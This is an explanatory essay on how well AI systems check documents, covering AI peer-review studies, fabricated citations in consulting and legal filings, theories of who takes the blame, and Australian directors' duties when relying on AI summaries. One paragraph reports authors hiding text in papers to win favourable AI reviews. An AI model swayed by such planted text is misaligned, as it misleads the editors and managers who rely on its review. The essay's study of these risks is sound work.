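Most errors are harder to check than a reference. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems, including two commercial review tools. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents per paper. The worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93.

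These errors were fairly difficult. Litvak's first set was too easy for the models, so he made subtler ones, some by deleting text. The test included no human reviewers, and an AI judged which comments matched the planted errors, while Litvak only spot-checked its judgments. Newer models may do better, but a research group that Litvak cites planted errors in papers from eight fields and got almost the same result, 71.6 per cent for its best set-up.

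The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, readers can't tell whether the researchers ran many tests and reported only those that worked.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and only about seven per paper matched a planted error. The rest may be real flaws in the original papers, invented problems or a mix of the two. Using all eleven systems would catch 93 planted errors instead of 71, but the reader would have to sort through more than 360 comments per paper, many of them duplicates.

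In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) did measure whether AI criticisms are right. They had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, which could also open the papers' data and code. A criticism passed if it was correct, significant and well supported.

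| Reviewer | Correct | Passed all three tests | Passing ratings in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% | 544 |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% | 244 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 260 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 236 |

On average, GPT-5.2's criticisms were better than the best human reviewer's, although they were wrong more often. Kim and colleagues limited each AI to five criticisms per paper but set no limit for people, so the models could offer only their strongest points. The top-rated humans produced about twice as many criticisms that passed as the models did.

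The scientists' comments show how differently AI models and people read. AI reviewers opened the computer code, which one scientist admitted he or she doesn't do regularly because it takes so long. They also noticed when two sections of a paper contradicted each other. However, they objected to practices that are normal in a field, and sometimes complained that something was missing from a paper when it was there. One model criticized a study of air pollution for not correcting a known bias, although the paper described the correction with an equation.

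### Do AI readers share blind spots?

A company could have a second model check the first one's work, but the second check adds little if both models miss the same errors. If Litvak's eleven systems had missed errors independently, about one error in 6,500 would have escaped all of them, but seven in 100 did. Some errors are hard to find, and people might have missed those too. Several of the systems were also versions of the same model. Using models from different developers helped a great deal, but running the same model three times found nothing new.

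Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another, about 21 per cent of the pairs from two AI models made the same point, compared with 3 per cent of the pairs from two people. Part of this gap arises because the human reviews had about twice as many points, which creates many more pairs that don't match. Allowing for that, two AI reviewers seem to share most of their points, while two human reviewers share about a quarter.

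An AI reader may also share blind spots with an AI writer. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the model checking a report may miss the same things as the model that wrote it. Both may also rely on the same bad source, such as last year's brochure. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Litvak planted his errors in existing papers, and Kim and colleagues compared reviewers with each other, so neither study tested whether AI readers are worse at finding the errors that AI writers make.

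### Do AI readers prefer AI prose?

AI readers may also be too lenient with text that sounds like their own. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues showed language models two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The models chose AI-written product descriptions much more often than people did. When GPT-4 wrote the AI version, the models chose it 77 to 95 per cent of the time, and people chose it 36 per cent of the time.

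*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data and found no sign that models favour their own writing over other models' writing. The data would almost certainly have revealed a preference of 5 percentage points. If newer models behave the same way, a company can't avoid the bias towards model-written text by writing with one developer's model and checking with another's.

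*LLM-REVal*, a simulation study by Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), found that the bias extended to whole papers. An AI wrote papers on the same topics as 100 real ones, and AI reviewers scored both. The AI-written paper won 66 per cent of the matched comparisons and the human one 26 per cent, while human judges showed no such preference. The AI had predicted its results without running any experiments, so the AI reviewers often scored made-up findings above real ones. They also gave persistently low scores to some human papers that discussed risks or fairness, which would be a problem if an AI reviewing supplier-risk reports did the same.

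Real conferences show less favouritism. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews rated AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than human reviews did, on a ten-point scale, and other papers only 0.25 points higher. But AI-assisted papers were weaker on average, and AI-assisted reviews gave weak papers higher scores than human reviews did, whether or not the papers were AI-assisted. When Sharma and colleagues compared the reviews of each paper within groups of similar quality, the additional increase for AI-assisted papers was no longer statistically significant. Some groups contained few AI-assisted papers, so the comparison could have missed a small bias.

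Leniency may matter more than favouritism. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers on its own, it rated nearly all of them 6 or 7 out of 10, whether they were good or bad. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) also found that language models give higher ratings than people. But the models in Kim and colleagues' study, which were instructed to list criticisms, often overstated minor problems. A manager would therefore probably learn more by asking an AI for specific errors than by asking whether a report is good.

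### An AI check compared with no check

Suppose, as before, that 10 per cent of drafts contain an error. If an AI reader catches 71 per cent of the errors and someone corrects them, 2.9 per cent of drafts go out with one. This is far better than signing everything unread, but worse than the 0.85 per cent that remains when a person checks each draft for 12 minutes. In Lijo's model, the manager should still spend about 6 minutes checking each draft after the AI. He may need longer, because the remaining errors are the ones the AI couldn't find.

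False alarms can use up the time saved. If the AI makes 51 comments and the manager spends 15 seconds on each, he has spent almost 13 minutes before checking anything himself. Judging a criticism properly takes much longer. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists spent an average of 4.3 hours per paper rating human and AI criticisms. The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi cites, argues that judging whether an AI review is any good takes as much work as reviewing the paper.

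Writers can also manipulate AI readers. Some authors have hidden text in their papers to get favourable reviews from AI reviewers, much as ICML hid its instructions. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments in which such attacks worked, and *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) treats them as one of the main risks of AI reviewing. A supplier that knows an AI will read its brochure could try the same.

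When an AI does the checking, even if it does it well, nobody can answer for the judgment. ICML holds reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, and ICLR warned that very poor reviews could get the reviewers' own papers rejected, whether or not they used AI. Neither conference can hold a model responsible. If the valve company's executive asks why the supplier is low-risk, a manager who has read the report can explain what persuaded him, but one who has only run an AI check can just forward its comments. Those comments may be enough for a wrong address or a fake reference, which anyone can confirm, but someone still has to decide how much risk the company should accept.

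### From peer review to the office

Peer review is in some ways a stronger check than an office approval chain. Reviewers usually work separately at first, and each receives the full paper rather than a colleague's summary. They also expect to turn papers down (ICLR accepted only 27 per cent of its 2026 submissions). A manager who sends back a supplier report, by contrast, may hold up a renewal. ICML could also punish careless reviewers by rejecting their own papers, while the valve company had no obvious equivalent.

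Offices have some advantages over peer review. Checking reports is part of the manager's job, while most peer reviewers are unpaid volunteers. The manager can also ask the analyst a question and get an answer the same day.

For an AI reader, the most important difference between a scientific paper and a workplace document is where the evidence is. A paper is supposed to contain most of what readers need to judge it, but the supplier report did not mention the plant closure. An AI given only the report would have found two plants mentioned on page 14 and no reason to object. With the whole folder, it could have compared page 14 with the call notes, and AI readers are fairly good at finding contradictions.

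## When an unread document fails, who takes the blame?

Suppose the supplier's only remaining plant floods a year into the contract, and the valve company has to halt production. The executive wants to know why everyone thought there were two plants. She, the manager and the analyst all approved the report, so the company can't tell from the approval log which of the three to blame.

Several large firms have had to answer publicly for unchecked documents since 2025. The consulting firms mostly withdrew or corrected the documents without blaming a particular employee, and one returned part of its fee. Courts more often blame the individual lawyer who signed.

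### Three firms with checks on paper

Deloitte charged the Australian government A$440,000 for a report on the IT systems that enforce welfare rules. In 2025 an academic noticed that it cited publications that don't exist. According to Byteside's *Accountable for every sloppy word*, Deloitte first stood by the report, then conceded the errors, apologised and refunded almost A$98,000. Deloitte explained that "oversight processes were not followed on this occasion", confirming that it had checks, but it didn't say who had skipped them.

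Deloitte then replaced the references, and academics found that some of the new ones had little to do with the text they were meant to support. Carolyn Adams of Macquarie University, whose work appeared in a footnote, said a student who did this would fail.

Later that year Deloitte had to revise a report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. One reference credited Gail Tomblin Murphy, an adjunct professor of nursing, with co-writing a paper that doesn't exist. She had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. Deloitte told Fortune (2025) that AI had only supported "a small number of research citations" and that the corrections did not affect the findings. That may be true, since a claim can be correct even if its reference is fake, but readers then need to know what other evidence supports the findings.

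The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had more elaborate checks. In April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for liquidators trying to recover billions of dollars for victims of an alleged fraud. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring group, wrote to the judge that the motion contained AI "hallucinations". He attached roughly 40 corrections to the motion and related papers. The errors included wrong volume numbers and quotations that were not in the cited cases.

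Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* (2026) reproduces much of Dietderich's letter. The firm required two training modules on AI, tracked who completed them, and told lawyers in its office manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". He wrote that the firm's AI policies "were not followed". A separate citation review then missed both the AI errors and others that seem to have been ordinary human mistakes, so the review would probably have been weak even without AI.

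Boies Schiller Flexner, an opposing law firm, found the errors. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Dietderich apologised to the judge on behalf of his whole team and phoned Boies Schiller to thank them. His firm rechecked everything else it had filed in the case and found only minor or clerical errors, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. The errors also affected the firm's clients, the liquidators, who Above the Law estimates lost a couple of weeks.

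In May 2026 the Canadian arm of the accounting firm EY withdrew a 44-page study of loyalty-points fraud, which its consultants had used to market cybersecurity services. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* had shown that most of the web addresses in the study's list of sources were broken or fake. The study also contained a contradiction that a reader with no knowledge of loyalty schemes could have caught. One page valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion, and another gave the same figure for unredeemed points alone. Since the study put the unredeemed share at no more than half, the second figure implies a total of at least $400 billion.

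GPTZero scans consulting firms' reports for fake references and has a commercial reason to do so, since it sells software that detects them. It counted 16 hallucinated citations out of 27 in EY's cybersecurity report, according to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*. The Australian technology association ACS puts the share of hallucinated citations above 70 per cent, possibly confusing it with GPTZero's estimate that 72 per cent of the report was AI-generated.

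The study credited two partners and a senior manager. EY said it was reviewing how the study came to be published and that the study was not connected to any client's work, according to a Financial Times story reposted by the trade association BIIA. In a separate paper on managing hallucinations, EY warns that they can damage client trust and its reputation. As far as is publicly known, neither EY nor the other two firms disciplined anyone.

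The other two members of the "Big Four" accounting firms soon had similar trouble. KPMG withdrew a report on AI after organisations including the bank UBS said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). According to *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026), PwC's Middle East reports had fake footnotes, one with a link ending in "chatgpt.com". *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reports that in November, critics accused the firm of publishing research with up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

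### How often courts find invented material

Courts publish their decisions, so lawyers' failures are easier to count than consultants'. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated errors in filings. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, apart from a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Most entries involve fake citations. An accusation from the other side isn't enough, and a fake citation that no judge mentions doesn't appear. The total is therefore a minimum, and it can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write.

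When the legal-data company Vaquill AI analysed the database in October, people representing themselves accounted for 885 of its 1,492 American cases and lawyers for 587. The database recorded a professional sanction in only 116 of the lawyers' cases, or about one in five. In the 158 cases with a dollar figure, the median was $3,000, and these figures could include the other side's legal fees.

The number of cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". He had logged another 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, though recent counts may rise as more decisions are found.

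Whoever signs a document may be blamed for its errors whether or not AI was involved. On 4 December the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with an appeal brief that cited two non-existent cases. The lawyer denied that anyone had used AI to write that part but could not explain where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court never settled whether AI was used. The court still referred her to its disciplinary counsel, because lawyers must verify their citations however they produce them.

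### The failures that nobody can prove

Fake references make up most of the known cases, partly because anyone can check them, as in peer review. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) sorts legal mistakes by what it takes to catch them. The supplier report could contain similar mistakes.

| Mistake | In a legal brief | In the supplier report | What exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
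| Invented source | A case that doesn't exist | A credit report that nobody wrote | A quick search |
| Misstated source | A real case that doesn't support the point | Delivery records that show delays, cited as proof of punctuality | Reading the source |
| Outdated source | A ruling that a later court set aside | Last year's brochure | A record of what has changed since |
| Poor judgment | A concession the client didn't need to make | A rating of "low risk" | Someone who knows the client or the supplier |

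Suppose 10 of 100 flawed documents contain invented sources and the other 90 contain poor judgments, and outsiders expose half of the invented sources but only 2 per cent of the poor judgments. Invented sources would then make up about three-quarters of the known failures but only a tenth of the actual ones. The real proportions are unknown, but invented sources must be overrepresented among known failures.

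Research on AI errors has the same bias. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that scientific papers gained at least 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. Yin chose references because they are easy to verify. No comparable estimate exists for unsound conclusions.

Correcting a document can also make its errors harder to find. In a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants pointed out that a brief contained made-up quotations and misdescribed the cases it cited. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) found that the lawyer had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions. In an Oregon case that Vaquill AI describes, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that relied on them, which the judge called a coverup. Deloitte's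 irrelevant new footnotes were a milder example.

Exposing the known cases also depended on outsiders with a reason to check: an academic who knew the literature, a rival law firm, and a company selling a detector. The supplier report has no such readers. The valve company may never learn that its report was wrong unless the plant floods, and even then the analyst can say that "low risk" was a reasonable judgment that turned out badly, which would be hard to disprove.

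### Does the blame land on the right person?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system fails and so protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She was writing about people who supervise machines such as autopilots. In *AI Workslop* (2026), the philosopher Karl de Fine Licht applies the idea to offices, where the employee who sends a bad document is easier to identify than the managers who set the deadlines.

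A person is in a moral crumple zone only if they are blamed for a failure that was partly outside their control. None of the three firms' cases clearly meets both conditions. Deloitte took the blame as a company. At Sullivan & Cromwell, Dietderich apologised in public, but he helped to run the department and presumably had a say in how it staffed and checked its filings. EY's study carried three names, but two were partners, who could surely have delayed a marketing paper until someone checked the links. A junior lawyer who had to check the emergency motion overnight might have been in a crumple zone, but no public information shows whether there was such a lawyer.

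According to Brinsa, the lawyer in the Delaware case had to pay $2,500 out of his own pocket, while his firm escaped any penalty. He led the firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm could point to a written policy and to training for over 200 staff. He did have control, because the other side had told him exactly what was wrong before he filed the correction. The outcome is still a warning about policies, because a firm that expects a policy to protect it has a reason to write one whether or not it gives its staff enough time to follow it.

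A second theory, the "problem of many hands", comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. He argued in 1980 that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for them. He still thought that each official should answer for what he or she personally contributed.

This fits Deloitte best, and probably fits EY too. Several people must have written, checked and approved the Australian report before officials accepted it. A refund settles what the firm owes but doesn't establish what each person did.

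Document chains are simpler than governments in that the reviews come one after another, so an error escapes only if every reviewer misses it. Nobody who could have caught it can say that a proper check would have made no difference. The valve company's three reviewers therefore share the blame, but the analyst had by far the best chance of preventing the error.

In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies describes a third possibility, the "accountability sink". This is a system in which decisions follow a rule book or procedure, so nobody can be held responsible when a decision goes wrong. The investor Tunguz gives the example of an airline passenger whose flight is late. The agent would like to help but can't override the computer, and neither can the agent's manager or that manager's boss. Davies thinks people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they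 can change it.

The consulting and legal cases don't fit this theory well, because people at those firms could have changed the documents and the rules required them to. The sink works when everybody follows the procedure, but Deloitte and Sullivan & Cromwell both blamed people for not following it. Cigna's claim reviews fit much better, because the doctor whose signature was on van Terheyden's rejection had not made a decision about him.

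### When is it wrong to hand over work like this?

These theories concern who gets blamed, but they don't settle who did wrong. De Fine Licht discusses "workslop", AI-generated work that looks adequate but lacks the substance the task requires, and argues that the text alone can't show whether its author was lazy. An employee who tried hard but lacked the time or expertise could send the same document as one who didn't try.

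He therefore looks at the harm instead. Harm counts for more if it is serious or if someone could easily have avoided it, and for less if it would have happened without AI. He also holds that the reason not to harm someone is usually stronger than the reason to produce an equal benefit, so the time a sender saves doesn't automatically make up for the time the recipient loses.

De Fine Licht's example of this last point is weaker than it should be. A worker saves 30 minutes by sending unreviewed AI output, and a colleague loses an hour fixing it. That is wasteful on any view, since the two lose half an hour overall. The harder case is one where the worker saves an hour and the colleague loses 30 minutes. His principle implies that this still needs further justification, while someone who only adds up the minutes would approve.

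From these considerations he draws three verdicts:

- **Wrong:** the work imposes a substantial burden that would not otherwise have existed, and the sender could have prevented it without an unreasonable sacrifice.
- **Permissible:** the harm is small or practically unavoidable, or the team has agreed to treat AI drafts as rough starting points.
- **Required:** in rare cases, sending limited AI-assisted work is the least harmful way to prevent something worse, such as a severe burnout or the collapse of several other tasks.

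The third verdict is the most controversial, and de Fine Licht limits it tightly. Ordinary convenience never creates a duty. Colleagues can agree to accept rough drafts, but patients, clients and citizens usually can't. A lawyer about to miss a deadline has no duty to file unchecked citations, and a clinician close to burnout has no duty to let AI write unchecked notes.

On this account, the analyst acted wrongly. The stakes were high, reading her own report would have taken about an hour, and she probably would have gotten the plant count right if she had written the report herself, since she had heard about the closure. The same tests apply to people who sign. The manager passed on a risk that he could have reduced by opening one attachment or asking one question.

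Someone can do wrong without deserving much blame. De Fine Licht argues that blame also requires control over the act and some awareness of its likely effects. A mandate to use AI or an impossible deadline reduces control, and poor training reduces awareness. He cites a survey of American desk workers by Liebscher and others, in which 52.5 per cent admitted sending some AI work they considered low-effort, low-quality or unhelpful. People sent more of it where they felt less safe raising problems. The survey can't show which caused which, but an employee who is afraid to call a deadline impossible has fewer ways to avoid sending bad work.

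In his view, managers usually deserve more of the blame because they decide how much work people get, whether speed counts for more than accuracy, and who has to check. He would start by changing workloads and training, and reserve punishment for high-stakes work and for people who repeatedly and deliberately leave others to fix their output. Harsh penalties could make staff hide their AI use and their mistakes.

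One way courts have punished carelessness without rewarding concealment is by going easier on lawyers who admit their mistakes. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In a Colorado case that Vaquill AI also describes, a lawyer noticed the problem before his hearing, didn't alert the court and falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it.

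### Output grows faster than accountability

De Fine Licht asks what each person owes the others, but even conscientious people may not be able to keep up. An essay from Stanford Law School, *AI and the Accountability Lag*, argues that AI makes it easy to produce another decision or document, while answering for one still takes a person's attention. Every disputed diagnosis or defective filing may need its own investigation, even if a machine produced thousands of them at once. Organisations respond by formally keeping a human reviewer who can no longer examine the work in practice, so accountability exists mostly in appearance.

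The essay borrows the idea of elasticity from economics. An institution's "accountability elasticity" is the degree to which its capacity to explain, stop, contest and correct decisions grows with its output. If the valve company doubles its reports and adds 25 per cent more review time, its elasticity by that measure is 0.25, and the time for each report falls from 60 minutes to 37.5. The essay's own test is to ask who would review the extra decisions, and who could stop the system, if an organisation used AI a hundred times as much.

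This explains Cigna's bulk rejections, which the essay also uses as an example, but it explains the three firms' failures less well. Sullivan & Cromwell's errors were in a handful of papers for one important case, and EY's study was a single document with three senior names on it, so nobody needed to read thousands of pages. The firms may have been producing far more documents than before, leaving less time for each, but their public statements don't show this.

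The argument is also too pessimistic about one part of accountability, checking references. Software can do this with little human effort, so these checks can grow about as fast as the output. Judging whether a supplier is low-risk, or explaining to a patient why an insurer won't pay, takes an informed person every time. If organisations automate the easy checks and leave the rest to overloaded reviewers, they will make fewer visible errors but continue to make poor judgments.

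### Did the signer have a choice?

Many people would find this too forgiving, since nobody forced the manager to mark the report as reviewed. Other people rely on a signature because they can't see what the signer did. If a busy afternoon excused the signer, signatures would mean little. American courts largely take this view of lawyers, holding whoever signs a filing responsible for it even if the error came from a research tool made for lawyers.

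The strict view is right when the signer had time to check, the authority to hold the document back and a real choice about whether to sign. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, had all three. They cited at least six non-existent cases. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by their brief and submitted the supposed rulings, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly for what they did after the warning. EY's partners also had a real choice, if they knew their names were on the study.

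Hobson (2026), in *The human in the loop*, adds that reviewers need a workplace that tolerates delay. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC could not have checked 400 affidavits a day, so it makes little sense to blame him for not working harder. But he also swore to personal knowledge that he didn't have, and lack of time can't excuse that. The consequences of refusing might reduce his blame. Debby Day read her files properly at Cigna, and she says her bosses told her to speed up. If honest work puts someone's job at risk, the people who set the pace deserve a good part of the blame for what gets signed.

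The valve company's manager had more freedom than that. Reading six reports properly would have taken about six hours, and he had perhaps four that afternoon. He could have read the four with the most at stake, including the one about the company's only supplier of pressure valves, and told the executive that he hadn't read the other two. His workload excuses him for leaving some reports unread, but not for ignoring the stakes or for recording six reviews that he didn't do.

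The analyst is most to blame for the wrong plant count, since she had two weeks and the call notes, and her name was on the report. Leaving aside any legal duties, the executive had the freest choice of the three. Nobody was hurrying her, and she could have asked the analyst a question before committing the company for three years. If she also decided how many reports the manager had to clear in an afternoon, she is more to blame than he is for the error going uncaught.

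## Does relying on an AI summary excuse the person who decides?

The valve company's executive could defend the renewal by saying that nothing in her AI summary looked wrong. If she were a director of an Australian company, this probably wouldn't excuse her. Australian judges expect directors to read and understand the papers for the board's decisions, and the law that protects directors who rely on employees or experts does not mention software. But no court appears to have held anyone liable for relying on an AI summary. The clearest warning from a judge came in March 2026, as a side comment in a case about a casino company.

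### The Star Entertainment case

Star Entertainment is one of Australia's largest casino operators. Its biggest customer was Suncity, a junket operator, which brings high-spending gamblers to casinos. Star's turnover from Suncity reached about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year, according to *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies. Star gave Suncity a private gaming room despite the risk of money laundering. It also let customers gamble with money from China UnionPay cards, which the card company prohibited, and misled its bank about this.

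In December 2022 ASIC sued 11 of Star's current and former directors and officers. It accused them of breaching section 180 of the Corporations Act, which requires the care and diligence of a reasonable person in the same position. Two executives admitted breaches before the trial. Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court ruled on the other nine on 5 March 2026, in *ASIC v Bekier*.

Matthias Bekier, the former chief executive, lost on four of ASIC's seven claims against him, and Paula Martin, the former general counsel and company secretary, lost on all three of hers (Hanrahan, *ASIC and The Star*, 2026). Bekier had not dealt properly with a KPMG report on weaknesses in Star's controls against money laundering. Neither properly informed the board about the card problem. Lee later ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and Martin A$400,000, and barred them from managing companies for six and seven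 years. Both filed appeals in July, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026).

The seven non-executive directors, who sat on the board but didn't run the company, won their case, and ASIC decided not to appeal. But Lee rejected their argument that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that some important papers had arrived only minutes before a meeting.

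The Star directors won for another reason. Directors may rely on what managers tell them without checking it, unless they know, or with ordinary care would have known, of something that would make a prudent director suspicious. ASIC failed to prove that the Star directors had received such a warning. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* points out that some relevant information was in their papers, but managers had sometimes buried it in appendices or understated it in the chief executive's reports. Lee also saw a tension in ASIC's case, which accused the executives of telling the board too little and the board of failing to act on what it was told.

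Lee was still uneasy about how the board had worked. Mallesons' *Section 180 in action* quotes passages in which he wrote that the minutes showed little sustained scrutiny of management. One director had questioned how Star assessed customers' credit, and Lee noticed this because it was so unusual. The board's review may therefore have been nominal for many important risks, but that alone does not make it unlawful. ASIC had to prove the particular breaches it alleged.

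### When directors must read for themselves

Lee relied on the Federal Court of Australia's 2011 decision in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey*, which concerned Centro, a group that owned shopping centres. In its 2007 accounts, Centro's main business had reported about A$1.5 billion of short-term debts as long-term, and its retail arm had done the same with another A$500 million. The accounts also left out guarantees worth about US$1.75 billion. All seven directors had approved the accounts.

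Justice Middleton described the directors as intelligent, experienced and conscientious, but found that each had breached the duty of care. He held that because the law requires directors to approve a company's accounts, each director must read the accounts, understand them and compare them with what he or she already knows. The Centro directors knew about the debts and guarantees, or should have known, so a careful reading would have exposed the errors.

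The two cases came out differently largely because of what the directors knew. The Centro directors were much like the valve company's analyst, who could have corrected her report from what she already knew. Star's non-executive directors were more like the executive, because the people below them had left out or played down what mattered.

Middleton also held that a board can control the information it receives, so directors can't excuse themselves by saying there was too much of it. Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context* reports that Lee agreed, and complained that these "sage remarks" had been ignored. The article gives 300 to 700 pages as a routine length for a set of board papers. If 22 pages take an hour to review, as they might in the supplier report, 700 pages would take about 32 hours. With six board meetings a year, each director would have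 about 190 hours of reading. The judges say the board should insist on shorter papers.

Neither case requires directors to read everything their company produces. Lee accepted that directors can leave operational matters to managers, but not an important matter that is specifically for the board to decide. Whether the valve contract is such a matter would depend on the company, but a three-year supply of a part with only one source might well be.

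### What the judge said about AI

Lee thought that board papers had grown longer partly because the managers who write them want protection. If they include everything, nobody can accuse them of hiding anything. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *AI and board reporting* recounts that directors respond by reading what looks central, scanning the rest and assuming that someone would have highlighted anything alarming.

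He also wrote that it would be naive to deny that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings. In a recent survey of 104 US public-company directors, 82 per cent had used generative AI for board work within six months, according to Thompson Coburn's *Directors' Use of AI is Outpacing Governance* (2026). Lee did not object to such help in itself, but he worried that directors would come to rely privately on AI summaries without any agreed policy, and that companies would use the summaries as an excuse for sending bloated papers. He wrote that the duty under section 180 is personal and "requires informed human judgment".

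Lee wanted openness about both how managers use AI to prepare papers and how directors use it to condense them. Each use can encourage the other, because a manager who knows that directors will summarize the papers with AI has less reason to keep them short, and a director who receives 700 pages has more reason to use AI. According to Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026), Lee thought directors should receive papers they can digest without AI, rather than rely on it to cope with long ones.

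Seah and Marazita, of the law firm Wotton Kearney, describe these comments as obiter, meaning that they were not needed for the ruling and do not bind later courts. The conduct in the case took place before ChatGPT was released, so Lee didn't have to decide whether an AI summary had misled anyone. A judge who faces that question may still give Lee's remarks considerable weight, because no other Australian judgment had discussed directors' use of AI.

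Lee recommended the AICD's guidance, *AI use by directors and boards*, which treats relying on an AI summary of unread board papers as a red flag. It warns that regulators will expect directors to have analysed all the papers and will not accept reliance on summaries. The guidance is a professional body's advice, not a rule of law, and it seems stricter than the judgment, which lets directors rely on managers a good deal.

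The guide describes a more promising use for AI in one of its hypothetical examples. Directors read the papers on a proposed acquisition in Asia, then question a private model that has access to the company's old board papers. They learn that an earlier board considered a similar deal, and ask management for a further paper on it. Unlike a summary, which contains only part of what is in the acquisition papers, the tool gives these directors information that those papers lack.

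Few large companies seem to have public rules on this. Bell (2026), in *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that in April none of the 21 largest companies on the Australian stock exchange mentioned generative AI in its public board charter, though some may have private policies. Bell, who is Chief Justice of New South Wales, suggests that boards require managers to disclose whether they used AI in a paper, how they verified the output and whether they consider it reliable. Having to make such a statement might have led the valve company's analyst to read her report before submitting it. But she put her name on 22 pages she hadn't read, so she could also have ticked a box marked "verified" without checking anything.

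### Can a director rely on AI as on an employee?

Australian law gives directors several protections when they delegate work, take advice or make a commercial decision that turns out badly. Bell doubts that these protections fully cover directors who rely on AI output.

| Protection | What it requires | The difficulty with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegating a power | The board gives the power to a person whom the director reasonably believes to be reliable and competent | An AI tool is not a person |
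| Relying on advice | The advice comes from an employee, expert, fellow director or committee, and the director assesses it independently | The law does not list software, and the director may be unable to find out how it reached its answer |
| Business judgment | The director makes an informed decision in good faith, without a personal interest, and rationally believes it is best for the company | A director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation may not have made a judgment |

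The question is harder when a board gives a task to an employee who then has AI do it. Bell asks whether the employee must be competent at the task, at using AI, or at both, but does not answer. The valve company's executive would face the same problem, because she relied on an analyst and a manager who had relied on AI.

Losing one of these protections doesn't mean a director has broken the law. The rule on advice, for example, only creates a presumption that the director's reliance was reasonable. Without that presumption, the regulator would still have to prove that she failed to take reasonable care.

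Whether the executive is excused would depend a good deal on where the missing information was. She would not have learned about the plant closure from the 22-page report, because it appeared only in the analyst's call notes. She could fairly say that nothing in the papers gave her reason for suspicion. The two missing audits in the earlier example are different, because the report stated plainly that nobody had completed them. A court could decide that she should have known about them, even though her summary left them out. An AI summary is therefore riskiest for its reader when it omits a warning that is in the full paper.

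A note from a human assistant would not automatically have excused her either, because she would still have had to make her own assessment. The rule on advice could apply to the note, since an assistant is an employee, so the law would treat it differently from an AI summary, though the difference might be small.

Some legal scholars see a risk in not using AI. Directors must inform themselves before they decide, and Patrick O'Malley, whom Bell quotes, expects courts to increasingly ask whether a board used all the AI tools that could have helped. Bell thinks it may go too far to expect boards to consult everything AI can find, and that a board should ask whether it has enough reliable information to decide.

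Both concerns can be right. An executive who has a tool compare the supplier report with the analyst's folder is better informed than one who reads only the report. An executive who reads only a three-line summary is worse informed than either. A future court could reasonably criticise a director both for failing to run the comparison and for relying on the summary.

### What courts have decided so far

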